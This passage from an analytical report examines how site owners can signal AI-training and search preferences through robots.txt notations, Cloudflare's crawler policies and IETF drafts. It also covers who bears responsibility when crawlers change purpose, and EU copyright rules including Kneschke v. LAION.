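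Cloudflare assigns a bot to every category that matches its behaviour, so Googlebot counts as both Search and Training. Lee and Becker wanted operators to run a separate crawler for each use, so that site owners could tell why a crawler was visiting.

In August, Cloudflare decided to accept disclosure in place of separate crawlers. Lee, in *Say it once*, set out what the operator of a crawler that combines search and training must do to keep its access to sites that disallow training:

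- The crawler must respect a robots.txt preference against training.
- Site owners must have a way to opt out of AI summaries.
- The operator must show owners which of their pages it made available for training, along with figures on search results.
- The operator must be able to show publicly that refusing training does not harm a site's ordinary search results.

If a site disallows training, Cloudflare still blocks crawlers that don't meet these conditions. It also publishes examples of good and bad practice by the major operators.

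A site can test only some of the conditions. If a bakery opts out of AI summaries, its owner can search for "sourdough starter smells of vinegar" and see whether the summary still links to the bakery's page. It is harder to check whether opting out hurts the page's search ranking, because rankings change for many reasons. To find out whether its pages were used for training, the bakery depends on the operator's own report, although the owner could notice if the report included a page they had refused.

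The reporting condition was the most ambitious. PPC Land noted in August that no major operator gave site owners a page-by-page account of what it had taken for training. Less than four weeks later, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) introduced the label "Accountable" as part of a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Crawlers with this label keep search access to sites that disallow training.

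At least one of the labels came before full compliance. Southern (2026) reported in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* that Google and Apple already honoured training opt-outs, but that Bing's support for the robots.txt rule was still pending. According to Rijo, Microsoft was aiming to add it in early 2027. Until then, a site that relies on Cloudflare's setting admits Bingbot, which doesn't recognise the site's refusal of AI training. An owner who wants to keep pages out of Microsoft's training also needs the old NoArchive tag.

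An unknown search engine might not get the same flexibility as Microsoft. Publishing the conditions at least shows newcomers what Cloudflare expects and lets site owners judge whether it holds large companies to the same standard.

Cloudflare's categories can also keep a site's choice up to date. If NovaBot starts as a search crawler and later collects training data, Cloudflare can add it to the Training category, and the bakery's existing rule for that category will apply. But Cloudflare first has to learn of the change, and NovaBot's requests may look the same as before.

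### Announcing a change of purpose

An operator could solve that problem by announcing a new use before it begins. Apple did not announce its training in time for owners to refuse it, and a Google manager recommended "silently" updating the company's rules on grounding. Even without a legal duty to disclose, an operator that wants to treat an unchanged robots.txt file as consent has a reason to give notice, because the unchanged file is better evidence of consent when the owner knew about the new use.

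#### What the notice would contain

A notice that a company "may use content to improve its products" would cover almost anything. To be useful, it has to name the crawler, the old and new uses, the starting date and a way to refuse. For example:

```
Crawler: NovaBot
Current use: search indexing
Additional use: AI training
Starts: 1 June 2027
Pages copied before that date: not used for training
To refuse: disallow NovaBot-Training in robots.txt
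Effect of refusing on search: none
```

The last line matters most to a site that depends on search traffic. If the owner could refuse training only by disallowing NovaBot, they would know about the change from the notice but have no real choice.

A precise notice need only describe the kind of use, not the model or product, which limits what it reveals to competitors about an operator's plans. Dataset publishers have a more serious problem. Common Crawl can announce its own plans, but not a new use by somebody who downloaded its archive years ago.

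#### Whom it would reach

Google and Microsoft can send messages to site owners who have registered with their webmaster services. Other crawler operators know a site's address but usually not who runs it. A notice on a documentation page, like OpenAI's revised wording about ChatGPT-User, reaches only the people who check that page.

A public log in a standard format would reach more sites, because hosting companies and firewalls could read it automatically and apply their customers' choices. Cloudflare has suggested logging bots' identities, and the same log could include their declared uses. It would also preserve what an operator had declared on a given date, which would help in a later dispute about what an owner had agreed to. A photographer whose pictures are on someone else's platform still wouldn't get the notice unless the platform passed it on.

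Even a well-publicised notice can mislead. After Cloudflare revised its plan for September, Rijo found that one of the company's documentation pages still described the July version. A site owner who relied on that page would have expected that refusing training would block Googlebot.

#### How much time owners would need

The notice period has to be longer than the time a crawler may rely on a saved copy of robots.txt, which for Amazon's crawlers is up to 30 days. Otherwise a site owner could refuse in robots.txt before the deadline, and the crawler could still be using the old copy when the deadline passes.

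People need more time to react than crawlers do. Judging by how slowly reputable news sites responded to GPTBot, fewer than four in ten of the sites that eventually refused an AI crawler would have done so within a one-month notice period. A firm deadline might have made them act sooner, and some were probably reacting to crawlers that appeared later. But these were news organisations, many with technical staff, and a small business such as a bakery would probably take longer.

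Companies have given longer notice when changing their controls. Cloudflare allowed 11 weeks between its July announcement and the planned change. Microsoft announced its new Bing settings about three months before they are due to take effect. Similar notice seems reasonable for a new use of crawled pages, and it would hardly delay a company that spends months preparing a training run.

#### What would happen to old copies

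Suppose NovaBot copies 400 of the bakery's pages for search by 1 June and another 100 after that. The number of pages its operator can use for training depends on the rule for the old copies and on whether the bakery's owner responds.

| Rule for copies made before 1 June | Pages used if the owner refuses in time | Pages used if the owner does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| The operator may train on them regardless | 400 | 500 |
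| The operator may train on them unless the owner refuses | 0 | 500 |
| The operator may not train on them | 0 | 100, or up to 500 if NovaBot fetches the old pages again |

Under the first rule, the notice comes too late for most of the site. The second rule gives attentive owners full control but treats other owners' silence as permission for every page. The third rule keeps to the purpose for which NovaBot originally made the copies, and the operator could apply it by storing a date with each page.

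Refetching weakens the third rule. NovaBot has to revisit pages to keep its search index current, so within a few months it might have new copies of everything still on the site. The rule would then protect only pages the owner had since deleted or changed. To protect the other pages when an owner hasn't responded, the operator would have to exclude every page it first collected only for search, including later copies, until the owner agreed to the new use.

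## Stating how content may be used instead of who may fetch it

With a notice like NovaBot's, the operator has to announce each new use. With a usage preference, the site owner states in advance which uses of a page are acceptable after a crawler has fetched it. An operator can then check its plans against that statement, and the owner doesn't need to know the crawler's name.

Suppose the bakery's owner wants search engines to list the sourdough page but doesn't want anyone to train AI models on it. The owner can now express at least part of this preference in robots.txt in three ways.

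### One wish in three notations

Cloudflare introduced the first, Content Signals, in September 2025:

```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

Cloudflare defines "search" as building an index and returning links and short excerpts, but not AI summaries. The "ai-train" signal covers training and fine-tuning, and "ai-input" covers feeding a page to a model, including for grounding. Cloudflare put the two values shown here into the robots.txt files it manages for customers, but left out "ai-input" because it didn't know what those customers wanted. An owner who omits a signal neither grants nor refuses permission for that use.

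The second notation comes from the IETF's AI Preferences working group, which began work in early 2025:

```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: search=y, train-ai=n
```

The two lines look alike, but their values are not interchangeable. The group's vocabulary, edited by Keller and Thomson, accepts only "y" and "n" as values, and software must ignore any label it doesn't know. An owner who wrote "Content-Usage: search=yes, ai-train=no" would therefore express no preference about either use.

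The IETF's *Short Usage Strings for AI* (2025), a forerunner of this notation, gave an even shorter example, "ai=n,search=y". Its "ai" term covered both training models and using them, so an owner could not refuse training while allowing grounding.

The third notation dates from 30 October 2026. It puts the name of a use where robots.txt normally has the name of a crawler:

```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
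Disallow: /
```

This refuses training but has no counterpart for search.

| Notation | Search yes | Training no | Separate choice about grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-Signal | search=yes | ai-train=no | ai-input |
| Content-Usage | search=y | train-ai=n | ai-use |
| __usage_ai-training | Cannot express it | Disallow: / | Cannot express it |

None of these lines restricts crawling. A training crawler that follows the bakery's preference may still request the sourdough page and use the bakery's bandwidth. A search engine can list the page only if the ordinary rules allow its crawler to fetch it.

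### Fetching first, then use

The working group has divided its work between two drafts. One defines the uses, and the other, *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), explains how an owner attaches a preference to a page. A crawler first checks the Allow and Disallow lines to see whether it may fetch the page. If it may, it checks the Content-Usage lines for the preferences that apply to the copy.

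Suppose the bakery would like AI models to know about its prizes, so it permits training on its press pages and nothing else. It also has a separate group for Googlebot:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /private/
Content-Usage: search=y, train-ai=n
Content-Usage: /press/ search=y, train-ai=y

User-agent: Googlebot
Disallow: /private/
```

| Page | A crawler the file does not name | Googlebot |
|---|---|---|
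| /sourdough.html | May fetch. Search allowed, training refused | May fetch. No preference |
| /press/award.html | May fetch. Search and training allowed | May fetch. No preference |
| /private/prices.html | Must not fetch. No preference | Must not fetch. No preference |

The owner copied the /private/ rule into Googlebot's group but forgot the Content-Usage lines. Googlebot follows only its own group, so the bakery has expressed no preference to Google about training. The same mistake once exposed the price list to GPTBot, and it can happen with Content-Usage because Content-Usage uses the same groups.

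Paths also work as before, with the longest match taking precedence. The line for /press/ has to repeat "search=y" because it replaces the general line for those pages. If an Allow and a Disallow rule have equally long paths, the crawler may fetch the page, but if two Content-Usage lines for the same path disagree, the refusal applies.

#### Pages that crawlers may not fetch

A preference applies only to pages that the crawler may fetch, so the bakery's price list has none. A crawler that obeys the file has no copy of the list to use, but an AI developer can get one another way, such as from a dataset that somebody compiled before the owner wrote the Disallow line. The owner has expressed no preference about how anyone may use that copy, even though the price list is the page they restricted most.

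#### Copies that already exist

Changes to a preference are not retroactive. Illyes and Thomson tie each copy to the robots.txt file that was current when the crawler fetched the page, allowing for the usual 24 hours of caching. A new preference takes effect for a page only after the crawler has read the new file and then fetched the page again.

The crawler in the bakery example held 400 of the bakery's pages after four years. If the owner now adds "train-ai=n", only copies fetched after that carry the refusal. Disallowing the crawler would stop it from fetching new copies, so under this draft, an owner who wants a refusal to cover pages that a crawler already holds has to let the crawler back in. Even then, the draft doesn't require the operator to discard its older copies, which carry no refusal.

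The draft allows an operator to apply the newest preference to everything it holds but doesn't require this, so an owner can't count on it.

#### Preferences sent with the page

The owner can also send a preference in an HTTP header, one of the lines of information that a server sends along with a page:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: text/html
Content-Usage: search=y, train-ai=n
```

Every crawler that fetches the page receives this header, including Googlebot, whatever groups the robots.txt file contains. The header also suits the photographer whose pictures are on a social network, because the network could send a different header with each member's pictures without listing thousands of paths in its robots.txt file. She would still depend on the network to offer the choice.

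If the header and robots.txt disagree, Keller and Thomson let any refusal override a permission, unless the recipient has another way to resolve the conflict. They also warn recipients against assuming they know whose preference they are reading. A line in robots.txt shows only that it came from the server. If the network wrote "train-ai=y" for all its members, an AI company could not tell from that line whether the photographer had agreed.

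### The current definitions

The newest version of the vocabulary, from September 2026, has three categories.

| Label | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| train-ai | "Using an asset to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model" | Training a model solely for tasks such as ranking or classification |
| ai-use | Giving a generative model a page that the user did not directly provide, as in grounding | Training |
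| search | Selecting pages and directing users to them, with a link to the original and excerpts that help users judge relevance | AI summaries |

An "asset" is any digital file or stream, so the definitions cover the bakery's photographs as well as its text. The owner's preference for each category of use can be "allow", "disallow" or "unknown".

The group hasn't settled whether a user who gives a chatbot the address of the sourdough page has "directly" provided the page. If that counts, a program like ChatGPT-User could fetch the page for that user without "ai-use" applying. Another disputed passage would require developers who distribute a model to pass on the preferences attached to its training material. This would help with chains of reuse like the one that starts with Common Crawl, where the final user may never have seen the site's robots.txt file.

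The draft includes a warning that its contents do not reflect the group's consensus. Keller and Thomson also say that the vocabulary does not ensure that anyone follows a preference. Even if the standard were finished, the bakery could use it to refuse clearly but could not be sure that anyone would comply.

### Why "search" is hard to define

"Search yes, training no" is unclear because search itself involves training. A search engine trains models on web pages to rank them, and runs those models when somebody types a query. If the bakery refused all training, Google might be unable to rank the sourdough page properly, and the owner would lose some of the visitors that "search yes" was meant to bring.

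The working group first tried to define search by whether it directed users to the place a page came from. This left unclear whether a small link under a long AI answer was enough. The definition also excluded model training, and search companies objected that training was integral to their products.

Microsoft suggested focusing on what a system displays. A search engine could process the sourdough page internally in any way, so long as it showed users only exact excerpts with a link. One advantage is that outsiders can check what appears on the screen, whereas they can't inspect Google's ranking models.

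Content used only for internal processing is hard to keep out of the output. A search engine that produces a list of links can rank pages with one system and display them with another. A chatbot can't separate these steps as easily. If it reads the bakery's page while deciding which other baking sites to quote, the bakery's advice may influence the answer even though the chatbot never quotes or links to the page.

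The September draft combines the two approaches. Permission for search includes permission to train models, but only if the operator uses those models and their output exclusively for search as the draft defines it. The search category also overrides the other two. An owner who writes "search=y, train-ai=n" allows Google to train a generative model on the sourdough page if Google uses the model only to help choose and present links, and not to write AI Overviews.

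This would be hard for a company whose AI features share models, and Google's head of search testified that some of Google's do. Google would have to keep a separate model for search or leave the bakery's page out of the shared one. The owner could see whether Google showed a link, but not which model Google had trained on the page.

The category's name is also confusing, because Google and many of its users consider AI Overviews part of Search. "search=y" allows links and excerpts but not the summaries Google shows above them. Some participants objected that such a narrow category does not describe what search products now do. The narrow meaning does match the old exchange of copies for visitors, which is probably what most owners have in mind when they ask to be in search only. But it will become harder to apply as search engines write more answers and chatbots provide more links.

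### The October 2026 proposal

A Content-Usage line has no effect on a crawler whose software doesn't recognise it. Google's parser, for example, drops unfamiliar lines (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*). Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, proposed a way around this in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* on 30 October 2026. The proposal keeps the existing kinds of line and adds a name, "__usage_ai-training", which Kelley calls a policy token. The token contains only letters, underscores and a hyphen, so it has the form of a valid crawler name, although no crawler uses it.

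The bakery could write its wish about training like this:

```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

In this group, Disallow expresses a preference against training and Allow a preference for it. The longest matching path takes precedence, as usual. Kelley's aims, according to Rijo, include letting owners set preferences for individual paths and sparing them from repeating existing rules. One group addresses every participating company, so the bakery's separate group for Googlebot no longer interferes.

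#### Why the wildcard group does not count

The wildcard group normally applies to any crawler that the file doesn't name, but it never applies to the policy token. If it did, millions of old files would express preferences their owners never intended. An owner who wrote "User-agent: *" with an empty Disallow line in 2010, to welcome search engines, would now be treated as favouring AI training. A shop that disallowed its internal search pages to reduce server load would be treated as objecting to training on them.

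A site without a "__usage_ai-training" group therefore states no preference about training. Kelley notes that this was true of every robots.txt file that existed when the proposal appeared. An AI company's engineer has thus proposed a rule that doesn't treat an open robots.txt file as a statement in favour of training, or a restrictive one as a statement against it. The bakery's default-deny file, for example, keeps out crawlers that obey it but doesn't express a preference about training.

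#### What the four companies have promised

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced support on the day Kelley submitted the draft, and Kelley told the working group's mailing list that Anthropic had started implementing it. The four companies differ on when they will start and what a refusal will cover.

| Company | Start | Effect of refusing through the shared group |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Implementation has begun, with no completion date | Refuses training, though rules that name ClaudeBot take priority |
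| Google | Early 2027 | Refuses training and Gemini grounding, unless the file names Google-Extended |
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027, as it crawls each page | Refuses training only |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months", as of 30 October 2026 | Refuses training of foundational generative models |

A refusal through the shared group would have a wider effect at Google. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes John Mueller as saying that Google plans to treat such a refusal as if the site had disallowed Google's existing token, Google-Extended. That token also governs Gemini grounding, so a bakery that refuses only training would also lose its links in Gemini's answers.

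The owner can get the links back by adding a second group:

```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /

User-agent: Google-Extended
Allow: /
```

But this also permits Google to train on the site. The bakery can refuse training and keep grounding at Microsoft, but not in Gemini.

Microsoft goes further than the proposal. In addition to its separate preference for grounding, it will let a site owner set a training preference for a single page, using a tag or an HTTP header. The page's preference will override robots.txt.

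According to Sasson, Microsoft will ignore all of a site's old NoArchive and NoCache tags once it detects either new preference. A newspaper that adds the shared group to refuse training at all four companies may therefore lose its existing protection against grounding at Microsoft, unless it also sets the new grounding preference.

OpenAI says its existing crawler controls will continue to apply alongside the signal, but it hasn't explained what happens if they conflict. Suppose the bakery allows GPTBot by name but refuses training through the shared group. Anthropic's approach to ClaudeBot suggests that training is allowed, while Keller and Thomson's rule that any refusal counts suggests that it is refused. Until OpenAI decides, the owner can avoid the conflict by stating the same training preference in both groups.

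#### The proposal's standing

Kelley's proposal is an individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed and that has no formal standing in the standards process. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and according to Cooper the IETF receives more than 1,000 a year. The two drafts on vocabulary and attachment are further along because the working group has adopted them, which means that participants roughly agreed to pursue those approaches.

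The group could adopt Kelley's draft, merge it into the attachment draft, or do neither. No adoption had been reported by early December 2026, and the current version expires on 3 May 2027. Cooper thinks the formal status may not matter if the largest AI companies follow the signal and site owners start using it. The signal would then become the usual way to refuse training, whatever the IETF decides.

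*Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) stresses that publishers will still depend on each company to keep its promise. The pledges also cover only four companies, leaving out Apple, Amazon, Meta and ByteDance, whose Bytespider crawler ignored robots.txt in tests.

### The missing search preference

Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, complains instead that Google and Microsoft could have made it simple for a site to allow search but refuse AI training, yet backed only a way to refuse AI training. Both companies support the proposal, and together they account for almost the whole web search market.

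Google responded, in Mueller's statement, that owners can benefit from the IETF's definition of training now, while discussion of the rest of the vocabulary continues. This makes some sense, because the companies can implement a refusal of training without first agreeing on the limits of search, and owners who have waited two years for a shared signal will get one sooner.

Timing doesn't fully explain the omission, though. According to Cooper, the group had also mostly reached provisional agreement on search after an in-person meeting at the end of August. The category still in serious dispute was "AI Use", the draft's term for grounding and other uses of finished models.

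Without the draft's search category, the bakery could still permit search by allowing Googlebot, but it would lose a shared way to limit what that permission covers. An owner who wrote "search=y, ai-use=n" would ask for links and excerpts and refuse AI Overviews in the same line, and every search engine that supported the standard would receive the same request. At present, the owner makes that choice separately in Google's Search Console and Microsoft's settings. A shared search preference would also require both companies to accept a definition of search that excludes AI summaries, which gives them a commercial reason to start with training.

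Cooper adds that the industry has shifted its focus from training models to using them. If so, the companies have made it easiest for sites to refuse training, which matters less to the sites' future traffic than AI answers do. Training on the sourdough page may slightly influence a model, but an AI answer that draws on the page can replace a visit today.

### A use nobody has foreseen

Preferences about use are meant to handle changes in a crawler's purpose, so they should be tested on a new purpose. Suppose that in 2029 a search company starts running an AI model over small firms' websites to score how likely each firm is to go out of business, and sells the scores to lenders. The model produces only a number. One of the firms, a bakery, allowed the company's crawler years ago and wrote "search yes, training no" in all three notations.

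- **Content-Signal:** The bakery gave no value for "ai-input", so it neither granted nor refused this use. Had it written "ai-input=no", the refusal would probably cover the scores, because Cloudflare's definition includes giving content to any AI model.
- **Content-Usage:** The preference is unknown. Even "ai-use=n" would not help, because that category covers only generative models, and the draft excludes models used for scoring.
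- **__usage_ai-training:** The bakery refused generative training. The lending model doesn't generate anything, so the refusal does not apply.

All three fail for the bakery as it filled them in. In the notation used earlier, A(p, t) stands for the uses an operator can make of page p at time t without breaking a robots.txt rule. An operator that respects usage preferences removes some of them:

```
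B(p, t) = the uses in A(p, t) that fall in no category the owner has refused for p
```

If a new use fits none of the defined categories, it stays in B, whatever the owner has written. The operator can still add uses to the list without any change to the file, but can no longer add one in a category the owner has refused.

Broad categories work better on this test than narrow ones. If someone invents a new way of grounding answers, "ai-use=n" will cover it without the owner having to learn a new token. A use that fits no existing category would need a new one. Under the draft, that requires another standards-track IETF document, and the first three categories have already taken nearly two years. The owner would then have to add the new label, and copies made in the meantime would carry no preference about that use.

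### Refusing everything, refusing by category and silence

An owner could avoid the problem by refusing every use except those named, much as a default-deny file refuses every crawler except those named. The bakery would ask for "search and nothing else", the request site owners make most often. That would rule out the lending scores without anyone having to predict them.

The current vocabulary has no category that covers all uses, and participants disagreed about including one. Supporters argued that a preference about all uses is easy to define and that many people hold one. If the category had existed ten years ago, a publisher could have refused uses it had never heard of, and AI companies might have had to negotiate before training on its articles. Opponents considered the category too blunt, because someone who refuses everything also refuses later uses they might have welcomed.

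A related objection to the IETF's work as a whole is that machine-readable refusals, written with large AI companies in mind, could restrict uses that the law permits without the owner's agreement, such as research, or that serve the public, such as making pages accessible to blind readers and detecting illegal material. The vocabulary classifies what someone does with a page, not who does it or who benefits, so "train-ai=n" applies equally to OpenAI and to a university building a translation model for a minority language. Koster thought in 1995 that whether a robot was acceptable might depend on whom it served, and owners still can't express that in a general rule.

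Keller and Thomson answer part of this objection. Under their draft, a preference does not affect exceptions to copyright, and a recipient may have good reasons not to follow it. The draft leaves that decision to the recipient and the law. This protects a researcher who reads the draft carefully and has access to a lawyer. It may do less for one who relies on a dataset publisher's automatic filter, which will probably remove every page marked "n" regardless of what the research is for. The same freedom also lets an AI company decide that its own purpose justifies ignoring the bakery's preference.

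Refusing by category leaves the owner open to new kinds of use, but it gives operators a request they can follow precisely and doesn't rule out uses the owner never considered. Categories also make permission clearer, because a line such as "train-ai=y" names the use. If the owner wrote that line, it is much better evidence of consent to training than an open robots.txt file.

In all three notations, silence means that the owner has expressed no preference, whereas the 1994 text let robots treat a missing file as a welcome. The practical effect may be small, because each operator still decides what to do when no preference is stated. A company that trains on everything its own rules don't exclude will keep using the bakery's pages, but it can't cite these notations as evidence that the bakery agreed.

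### Attaching terms or a price

Some site owners would allow a use of their content for a fee, which a yes-or-no signal can't express. Really Simple Licensing, which a group of web publishers and technology companies launched in 2025, adds a "License" line to robots.txt that points to a file of machine-readable terms. The owner can ask for attribution, or for payment each time a crawler fetches a page or a model uses the page in an answer. Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl works at the network level instead. It responds to a crawler's request with the status code 402 ("payment required") and a price, and supplies the page if the crawler's operator agrees to pay.

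Cloudflare can withhold the page until the crawler's operator agrees, whereas a licence line works only if the operator reads it and chooses to comply. But an operator that pays to fetch a page gets a copy, and unless the terms also limit how that copy may be used, the bakery could sell its sourdough page to a search engine and later find it in a training collection.

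## Who is responsible when the use changes

Suppose the bakery allows a search crawler and later finds its sourdough page in a training collection. The search company can say that the bakery admitted its crawler, the developer that trained on the page can say that it got the copy from somebody else, and the bakery can say that nobody told it about the new use. All three claims may be true, so someone has to decide which ones matter in assigning responsibility.

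### What each party knows and can do

The author creates a text or picture, and the site publishes it and controls the robots.txt file. The crawler operator copies the page. A dataset publisher may pass the copy on, and a model developer uses it for training or grounding. One party can have several of these roles. The bakery is both author and site, and Google is both operator and developer.

| Party | Before the crawl | When the use changes | After training |
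|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Can choose where to publish, but often can't edit robots.txt | Usually hears nothing | Can complain or sue, given evidence |
| Site | Can refuse the crawlers it has heard of | Sees the same requests in its log as before | Can refuse future visits |
| Crawler operator | Knows what the crawler is for | Knows of any new use of its own and can announce it | Can stop supplying the page |
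| Dataset publisher | Knows that strangers will use the copies | May learn of the new use from the news | Can delete its own copy but not other people's |
| Model developer | May have no contact with the site | Chooses the new use and can check for refusals | Can leave the page out of the next model |

A site has the most control over the use of its pages before they are crawled, when it knows least about later uses. By the time the use changes, the company that chose the new use has that control.

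### Four grounds for responsibility

A company should keep its promises to site owners, because the owners rely on them when they write their robots.txt files. If an operator says that disallowing its crawler keeps future pages out of training, it can't fairly blame the site when those pages are used in training anyway. But this argument applies only to companies that have made a promise. ByteDance publishes no documentation for Bytespider, so it has broken no promise about how it uses the pages. If operators were responsible only for keeping their promises, they would have a reason to publish nothing about how they use pages.

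Knowledge is a broader ground for responsibility. Whoever knows about a change can warn the others or call it off, and an operator knows its own plans long before any site does. Site owners can learn too. A newspaper that reported on GPTBot in 2023 can't claim in 2026 that it didn't know about AI crawlers. Knowledge has to include what a party could easily have found out. Otherwise, a developer could escape responsibility by downloading an archive without asking which sites had refused.

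One way to assign responsibility is to look at who gains from the new use. A developer that earns money from a model can be expected to bear some of the cost of respecting refusals. But this test is hard to apply because others also gain from the training data, including people who use a free chatbot and a start-up that wants the chatbot to mention its product.

The remaining reason to hold the operator responsible is that it may be able to prevent the problem more easily than site owners can. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should often place the cost of accidents on the party that can avoid them most cheaply. Suppose a new use affects a million sites, and each owner would have to spend ten minutes a year reading crawler documentation to notice it. Together, the owners would spend about 167,000 hours a year. If the operator needs 2,000 hours to notify owners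 and keep older copies out of training, it can prevent the problem with far less work. The 2,000 hours is a guess, but the true figure would have to be more than 80 times higher to reverse the comparison.

A crawler's operator can't easily find out what each site owner wants. For example, only a bakery's owner knows whether they want its website used to train a language model. The simplest arrangement is probably for owners to state their wishes once, in a standard form, and for everyone else to find and follow them.

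#### Where the grounds conflict

With Common Crawl, different grounds for responsibility apply to different parties. Common Crawl has promised to follow robots.txt, while the developers who download its archive get most of the commercial benefit. They also know what they are training, but many have made no promise about the pages CCBot collected.

The easiest way to prevent harm changes over time. Common Crawl can remove a page for everyone only until people start downloading the crawl. After that, each person who has downloaded it must delete the page from their own copy.

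An operator's promise can also conflict with what it knows about site owners' expectations. An operator might have promised in 2015 to use its crawler for "search and related services". A lawyer could argue that the phrase covers AI answers, but the operator knows that site owners in 2015 didn't read it that way. Here the operator's knowledge seems the better guide, because it chose the vague words and could have replaced them with clear ones when its plans changed.

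### The EU's reservation rule

EU copyright law leaves the first step, opting out, to the site or author. Article 4 of Directive 2019/790 lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital text and data to produce information. Under Article 4(3), this exception does not apply if the rightholder has expressly reserved that use in an appropriate manner, such as by machine-readable means for content online. A reservation does not affect the separate exception in Article 3 for scientific research by research organisations and cultural heritage institutions.

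A bakery that writes nothing hasn't reserved its rights, so the law permits a company to mine its sourdough page without its consent, provided the company stays within the terms of Article 4.

According to *A Thousand Times No* (2025), a discussion in the Journal of the Copyright Society, the meaning of "expressly", "rightholders", "appropriate" and "machine-readable" is still open to debate in the EU.

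The directive does not mention robots.txt. A Disallow line is machine-readable, but it is less clear that it expressly reserves anything. If the bakery disallows GPTBot, that is good evidence that it objects to training by OpenAI, but weaker evidence about other companies. A wildcard rule that an owner wrote to reduce server load is hardly evidence about mining at all. Google recently described the standard as covering crawling but not use, which makes it even harder to interpret an ordinary Disallow line as a reservation. A "train-ai=n" preference or the new shared training group would be much clearer.

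Article 4 has no rule about changes of purpose. According to a commentary on Mondaq, the Budapest Court of Appeal has treated large-scale scraping and indexing as text and data mining. If the exception covers both search indexing and AI training, an operator can switch from one to the other and still be covered. The operator may keep its copies for as long as mining requires, and Article 4 doesn't oblige it to tell the site that the purpose has changed.

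#### What AI companies have agreed to do

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, according to the law firm Revera. The policy must cover how they identify and respect reservations under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive, including through state-of-the-art technology.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Cooper notes that most of the largest American and European model companies have signed it. Measure 1.3 of its copyright chapter commits signatories to using crawlers that "read and follow instructions" in robots.txt, as quoted in slides from the W3C (2025). They must also comply with other appropriate machine-readable protocols for reserving rights. A company that signs therefore makes following robots.txt part of a commitment to a regulator,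 even though the protocol itself remains voluntary.

Measure 1.3 also partly deals with changes. Signatories agree to publish information about their crawlers and the robots.txt features they support, and to give rightholders a way to receive automatic updates, such as a web feed. This is the nearest existing arrangement to NovaBot's notice, but it doesn't oblige a company to wait before starting a new use. The Code also encourages signatories that run search engines to make sure a reservation against training doesn't directly harm a site's place in search.

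The Code is weaker on data that someone else collected. Its crawling commitments cover crawlers that a signatory runs or has others run on its behalf. Common Crawl gathers its archive for anyone who wants it, so it isn't clear that its crawler, CCBot, acts "on behalf" of a developer that downloads the archive. A draft from March 2025 would have committed signatories to making reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers behind such data had followed robots.txt, but the final version omitted this.

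Article 53 has no similar limit. It concerns reservations no matter who did the crawling. A developer whose policy was to respect the bakery's refusal when crawling its site, but ignore it when using a downloaded archive, would have trouble showing that it respects reservations.

### Kneschke v. LAION

The main European case on what counts as machine-readable involves a dataset publisher. LAION, a German non-profit association, built a public dataset of more than 5.85 billion image-text pairs for training generative AI. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V.* reports that LAION downloaded one of Kneschke's photographs from a picture agency whose website had a ban on automated downloading, written in ordinary language. Kneschke sued for copyright infringement.

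LAION's defences, according to Freshfields, were temporary copying, text and data mining, and the photographer's implied consent. Two Hamburg courts dismissed the photographer's claim because they found that the mining exceptions covered LAION's copying.

#### The Regional Court

The Regional Court ruled in September 2024 that the exception for scientific research protected LAION. The court therefore didn't have to decide whether the agency's prohibition was a valid reservation against other mining, but thought it probably was. According to *Landmark Court Decision in the EU*, the court reasoned that modern technology, including AI, can interpret a sentence written for people.

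The court also held that the agency was entitled to declare a reservation of rights and that Kneschke could rely on it. This helps authors whose work appears on somebody else's site, provided that site declares a reservation. A photographer whose social network allows every crawler would still have to reserve her rights another way.

#### The Higher Regional Court

In December 2025, the Higher Regional Court reached the same result on appeal but disagreed about the reservation. It held that the general exception, as well as the research one, covered LAION, because a reservation in natural language was not machine-readable in 2021, when the download took place (Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*). According to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), the court requires machine-readability so that mining can run automatically. Kneschke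 had not shown that software could act on the agency's reservation in the second half of 2021.

A language model in 2026 can read a website's terms and report whether they prohibit scraping, so the same sentence might count as machine-readable today even if it did not before. If so, an owner's unchanged words could gain legal effect as technology improves, much as an unchanged Allow line can come to cover new uses. But understanding one sentence is easier than finding the right page on millions of sites and applying its terms correctly each time. Garrigues takes the Hamburg ruling to require that automated systems be able to locate, interpret and apply a reservation reliably.

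heise online's *AI Training* reports that the Higher Regional Court also made the rightholder responsible for providing a machine-readable reservation, and the company that mines the content responsible for showing that it complied. This is close to the least burdensome arrangement described above, in which the owner states a wish and the data user carries it out.

Courts elsewhere have been both stricter and more lenient about the form a reservation must take. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* compares two cases, neither of them about AI training. In 2024 an Amsterdam court required a reservation that automated systems could detect and process in practice, though not in any particular format. In October 2025 a Danish court accepted that a ban on scraping in a publicly accessible web policy could be enough. Kneschke's case is now before the German Federal Court of Justice, according to Hogan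 Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*, and that court may disagree with the Hamburg court.

Until that is clear, a European site owner who objects to AI training on their content would be unwise to rely on a sentence in the terms of service. A robots.txt rule is easy to add and leaves less room to dispute whether software could read it.

#### What LAION's users may do

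LAION gave its dataset away, and commercial companies could use it. According to the translation in *The case of LAION* (Pesch, 2025), the Regional Court held that creating a free public dataset is non-commercial whatever third parties later do with it. This ruling protects LAION, but it doesn't make a company's later training on the dataset count as research.

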